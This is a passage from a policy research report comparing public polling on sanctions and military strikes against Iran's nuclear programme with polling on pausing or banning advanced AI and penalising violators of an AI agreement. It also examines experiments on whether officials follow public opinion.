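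That effect was small compared with some others. Respondents were 15 points more likely to choose a country if 170 countries supported the sanctions than if none did. With only 20 supporting countries, the difference was 6 points. A penalty imposed by a large coalition would therefore probably be easier to defend at home than one imposed by a single government. It would also be harder to evade, though the experiment did not test whether respondents had this in mind.

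Respondents preferred sanctions that hurt a country's leaders and spared its population. They were less concerned about harm to the population if most of it supported the abuse. But they were no more willing to accept higher food prices in return for sanctions that did less harm to civilians.

In Arı and Sonmez's experiment, the offence mattered most. Respondents were 25 points more likely to choose a country that tortured detainees or used forced child labour than one that restricted the language and religion of minorities. Heinrich and colleagues found little difference between an invasion and a crackdown. The findings are compatible, since an invasion and a violent crackdown are both very serious, while Arı and Sonmez compared offences that varied much more in severity. Neither experiment included a nuclear violation. The public might consider an illegal bomb test as serious as an invasion,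 but failing to declare an enrichment plant might seem closer to a technical breach because it has no visible victims.

Expected success also seemed to matter in Heinrich and colleagues' experiment but not in Arı and Sonmez's. Arı and Sonmez found that people were no less willing to sanction a country when earlier sanctions on it had failed, and they suggest that sanctions partly serve to express disapproval. Heinrich and colleagues told respondents directly how likely the new sanctions were to work, which is a stronger signal than a past failure.

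Arı and Sonmez made respondents choose one country in each pair to sanction, with no option to sanction neither. Their results therefore show which offenders people would punish first, but not whether they would punish anyone at all. For the same reason, the small effect of food prices does not prove that voters would accept higher prices.

### How the question changes support for force

Polls on force are especially sensitive to wording. In a survey taken after the 2015 deal, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 40% of Americans would send troops to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities if Iran broke the deal and restarted work towards a weapon. In a separate question, about 70% favoured using troops to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Support was far higher when the question emphasised the goal than when it described the military task. Smeltz and Kafura (2015) likewise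 reported that two-thirds would use troops to stop an Iranian bomb, more than would support air strikes after a violation, even though an invasion would be much more dangerous.

The alternative a poll offers matters at least as much. In 2012, Pew asked Americans to choose between possible military action and a possible Iranian bomb, and 63% accepted the military option. In May 2025, the University of Maryland asked Americans to choose between negotiating a limit on Iran's nuclear programme and trying to destroy it by force. As Smeltz and colleagues report, 64% chose the agreement and 24% chose force. Opinion may have changed in the 13 years between the polls, but much of the difference probably comes from adding a peaceful option that could succeed.

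The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that nearly 60% of Americans would back a nuclear strike on Iran that killed two million people if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Preble (2017), in *When the world's at stake*, took their work as further evidence that the typical American voter can be quite hawkish, even if many civilians would die. This is a strong objection to any claim that the public would never accept harsh measures. But the respondents were judging how to end a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. They might well have been much less willing to start a war over a violation that had killed nobody.

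People's judgments of force also depend on who uses it. Schwartz (2024) notes in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* that earlier surveys asked people only about nuclear strikes by their own government. He compared these with strikes by allies and other countries, and found that Americans were more likely to consider nuclear use unacceptable if an adversary was responsible. If the same is true of non-nuclear force, a public that approved of its own government bombing a violator might object to a rival doing so under the same rule.

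### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Smeltz and colleagues were surveying 1,144 Americans when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They asked about using "bunker buster" bombs, which can reach underground facilities, to weaken Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons. Only 27% were in favour, while 35% were opposed and 37% said they did not know enough to answer.

Support for bombing may appear to have collapsed since April, when 48% approved of air strikes, largely because people could easily avoid the question in June. In April, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported that 60% opposed sending troops and 35% were in favour, leaving only about 5% without a view. Among people who gave an opinion in June, 44% supported the bombing, close to the April figure for air strikes. The uncertain respondents might have divided differently if they had been forced to choose,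 and the June question named a particular weapon. Even so, the hypothetical April question may have measured the balance of opinion more accurately than its strength. Many of those who supported or opposed air strikes in April probably had no firm view.

Support was 25% before President Trump announced the strikes and 32% afterwards, while opposition stayed at about 35%. The rise came mainly from people who had been unsure. It is uncertain because it was small and each part of the sample had a larger margin of error than the whole survey's 3 points.

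Party loyalty had a much larger effect. The table compares the June 2025 answers with those in Pew's 2012 survey, as The Jerusalem Post reported them.

| | For force if necessary, 2012 | For bunker busters, June 2025 | June 2025, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 79% | 52% | 79% |
| Democrats | 61% | 13% | 20% |
| Independents | 58% | 20% | 34% |

Among people who gave an opinion, Republican support was the same in both surveys, while Democratic support fell by about two-thirds. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president in 2012, and Trump, a Republican, ordered the strikes in 2025. The pattern fits the idea that voters take cues from their own party's leaders. However, the questions differed, and Democrats had also become much more critical of Israel, which had begun the bombing, so this is not a clean test. Still, a poll about an unnamed future president would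 miss much of this effect.

Questions about a single strike also leave out the retaliation that might follow. IranPoll and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2020) reported that more than two-thirds of Iranians wanted their country to respond militarily if the United States, Israel or Saudi Arabia attacked one of its nuclear facilities. In June 2025, 56% of Americans said they would support air strikes on Iranian military facilities if Iran attacked American soldiers or diplomats in the region. Majorities in both countries would therefore support further fighting after such attacks, although 63% of Americans opposed sending troops to overthrow Iran's government.

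## Public support for penalties against AI violators, and its effect on leaders

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but no published survey seems to cover what they would do to a country that broke an AI agreement. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

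The question about speed did not mention any rule. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ban, stricter testing, or only more time to adapt. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a higher figure of 71% in May, but from a different pollster, so the difference does not show that concern has fallen.

### Support for a pause, a ban or a treaty

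Support for restrictions depends heavily on the alternative a poll offers. Some sponsors also have their own positions on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey from the firm that published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, the think tank behind *The AI Safety Majority*, favours a cautious approach to AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The news outlet Politico commissioned a poll in six countries, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results.

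| Sponsor and date | American sample | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
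| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | The bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |

Support for a ban or pause ranges from 21% to 68%. The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same people, who prefer a temporary ban to no rules but mostly prefer safety standards to either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The MIRI draft, which would prohibit large training runs for decades, is much closer to the ban than to safety standards. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters in another survey by Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent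 AI, which could be more encouraging to the draft's supporters.

A few poll questions included a drawback of caution. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Slower progress is easy to accept in a poll because nobody can say what they would have gained from faster progress, whereas higher prices or lost jobs would be easier to notice.

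Opinion was similar in the other countries Politico surveyed. The share preferring a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if it made AI development safer, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But the poll was taken on 13–15 September, just after AI researchers had publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone, so concern may have been unusually high.

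The lack of polling on penalties in China is a serious gap, because China would be one of the two main enforcers and one of the two most likely violators. The closest available figure comes from a KPMG study published in 2023, in which 86% of Chinese respondents were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% of Americans (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). This figure does not show whether Chinese respondents wanted their government to accept limits or punish other countries for breaking them. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticise their government.

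The best evidence on public support for an AI treaty concerns weapons. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and arguments on both sides, then asked for their views. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Most respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies might ignore the ban and gain an advantage. The proposal did not specify what the agency could do to a violator.

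Americans are also fairly open to international oversight. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but more than half of the other respondents picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Those surveyed also cared a good deal about American leadership in AI, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more out of 10. They might trust an international body to run AI systems and still object if it ruled against the United States.

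### The nearest questions about penalties

No published survey seems to have tested public support for sanctions, a chip embargo, sabotage or strikes against a violator of an AI agreement, or for the higher prices that some of these would cause. Pollsters could ask the same questions about a hypothetical AI agreement as they have about Iran's nuclear deal.

A June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans came closest to measuring support for penalties against foreign countries. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 63% wanted to outlaw exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Half thought the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% preferred to race ahead of China. These answers suggest some support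 for denying other countries the technology. But an export ban applies whether or not a country has broken a promise, and pollsters did not ask how far the United States should go against a country that refused the restrictions.

The nearest evidence on penalties for companies comes from a dispute over military use of AI. In February 2026, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* reported on an online survey of 1,976 adults about whether the AI company Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its technology for purposes such as domestic surveillance. Of those surveyed, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security. Using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply was opposed by 45% and supported by 35%.

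Anthropic was defending a limit on AI, so people who opposed this penalty might be eager to punish a company that broke such a limit. The University of Maryland survey is more encouraging for enforcement. In it, 78% supported letting the government audit AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives and require companies to fix any problems. Requiring fixes is much milder than imposing a large fine or a prison sentence.

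A violation might also make people want to copy the violator. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other countries developed them first. If China broke a training limit, voters might likewise want to abandon the limit, especially if their leaders told them that sanctions would take years to work.

### How AI differs from the nuclear case

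Many voters might see a prohibited AI training run as a technical breach and oppose harsh penalties for it. Such a run may look like ordinary computing from outside, and like an undeclared enrichment plant, it has no visible victims. People polled about nuclear weapons can picture Hiroshima, but AI has caused no comparable disaster.

Fear of AI is already widespread, however. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A serious accident could turn some of this fear into support for penalties, especially if investigators traced it to a country or company that had broken the rules.

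A data centre that trains a prohibited model can also serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users. Bombing it could kill its staff and disrupt those services, and the public tends to prefer penalties that spare civilians. Governments could stop some violations with milder measures, such as cutting off the supply of chips or switching off a data centre for a week, and voters who rejected an air strike might well accept these.

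Punishing a domestic company for a violation carries no risk of war and may be popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But voters may also use the company's products, work for it or own its shares. The company could argue that punishing it would help China, and many Republicans might agree. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reported that in a Politico poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

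### Whether officials follow public opinion

Public support for penalties affects enforcement only if leaders pay attention to it, or would-be violators expect them to. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of public opinion on 103 British parliamentarians and 826 American and British government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined being their country's national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had ignored a warning and attacked military bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of their country's troops. They then said how likely they were to advise a nuclear rather than a conventional response.

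The researchers randomly varied the results of an invented opinion poll. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

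The effect was statistically significant for both groups of government employees but not quite for the parliamentarians (p = 0.054), probably because there were so few of them.

An effect this large could determine whether a threat deters cheating. If *c* in the earlier deterrence example rose from 0.34 to 0.57, as the US employees' willingness did, the expected loss would rise from 27 to 46. Cheating would no longer be worthwhile, because the loss would exceed the gain of 30.

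Several features of the experiment suggest the effect would be smaller for AI. The invented polls differed far more than real ones usually do, with support at 81% in one and at most 19% in the other. If the effect were proportional, a 10-point rise in public support would increase officials' willingness by only about 3 or 4 points. In the scenario, thousands of soldiers had died and the country's leader had publicly promised a nuclear response, whereas an AI violation might not have killed anyone. Most of the participants were government employees recruited online, who do not face elections and were only imagining the decision.

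Public opinion mattered less in a second scenario, in which North Korea had used nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear response was 9 to 11 points higher when the public was in favour, and the effect was significant only among UK government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that strategic demands may outweigh domestic politics in such a crisis. The experiment cannot separate the effect of North Korea's arsenal from that of its nuclear attack. If the arsenal was the main reason public opinion mattered less, public opinion would probably also have less influence on a decision to punish China or the United States.

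Evidence on less extreme measures makes it more likely that the general finding applies to AI penalties. Smetana and colleagues cite an experiment by Anton Peez and Felix Bethke in which public opinion affected American foreign policy practitioners' views on sanctions against Russia. They also cite an experiment in which Israeli parliamentarians were 16 points more supportive of military strikes on Lebanon when the public favoured them.

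Public opinion can also deter a violator without changing any leader's mind. In a third scenario, participants judged whether India would retaliate with nuclear weapons against Pakistan. Among US government employees, 61% thought retaliation was likely if the Indian public opposed it and 82% if the public favoured it. The other two groups responded in the same way. A government planning a secret AI project might study polls in the countries that threatened to punish it. Strong support for sanctions would make their threat more believable, while a divided public could encourage the government to take the risk. Smetana and colleagues caution that observers may pay less attention to public opinion in non-democratic countries, so the effect might be weaker if the threat came from China.

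### Whether belief in the danger would be enough

MIRI's researchers do not expect present public opinion to sustain a strict agreement. They argue that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would take extreme measures to stop it, as governments did to win the Second World War. Such leaders would pay for better monitoring, demand intrusive inspections and, if nothing else worked, destroy a rival's data centres.

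American national security professionals are far from holding this belief. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Most had worked in the US government. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%, although 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050.

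Of the 56 practitioners who estimated both the chance of such a catastrophe and the highest chance society should accept, 61% already put the risk at or above that limit. But as a group, the practitioners rated testing AI models as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk and international coordination as the least effective. Greater concern might therefore lead officials to demand better tests at home before they considered confronting another country.

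Fear of AI does not always lead the public to support restrictions either. Only 48% of Americans in Politico's poll wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. This does not refute MIRI's argument, which concerns people who think extinction is likely. Only 17% of Americans said AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, and all of them may have wanted a pause.

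MIRI's argument is most convincing for quick or secret action, which requires only a few people to believe in the danger. A president can order a cyberattack without a public debate. Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 when only about a quarter of Americans supported strikes. Governments can also act quickly against their own companies. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in 2026, which forced the company to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

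Sanctions are different because they may have to last through several governments. Suppose each election has an 80% chance of producing a leader willing to keep them. They would then have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five elections, or 20 years of American presidential terms. A successful halt might also weaken support over time, since voters would continue to bear its burdens without seeing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

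Congress could require sanctions by law, as it did for nuclear proliferation in the 1970s, so that they depend less on each president's beliefs. But a president who doubted the danger from AI could still find reasons not to sanction a violator, as earlier presidents did with Pakistan.
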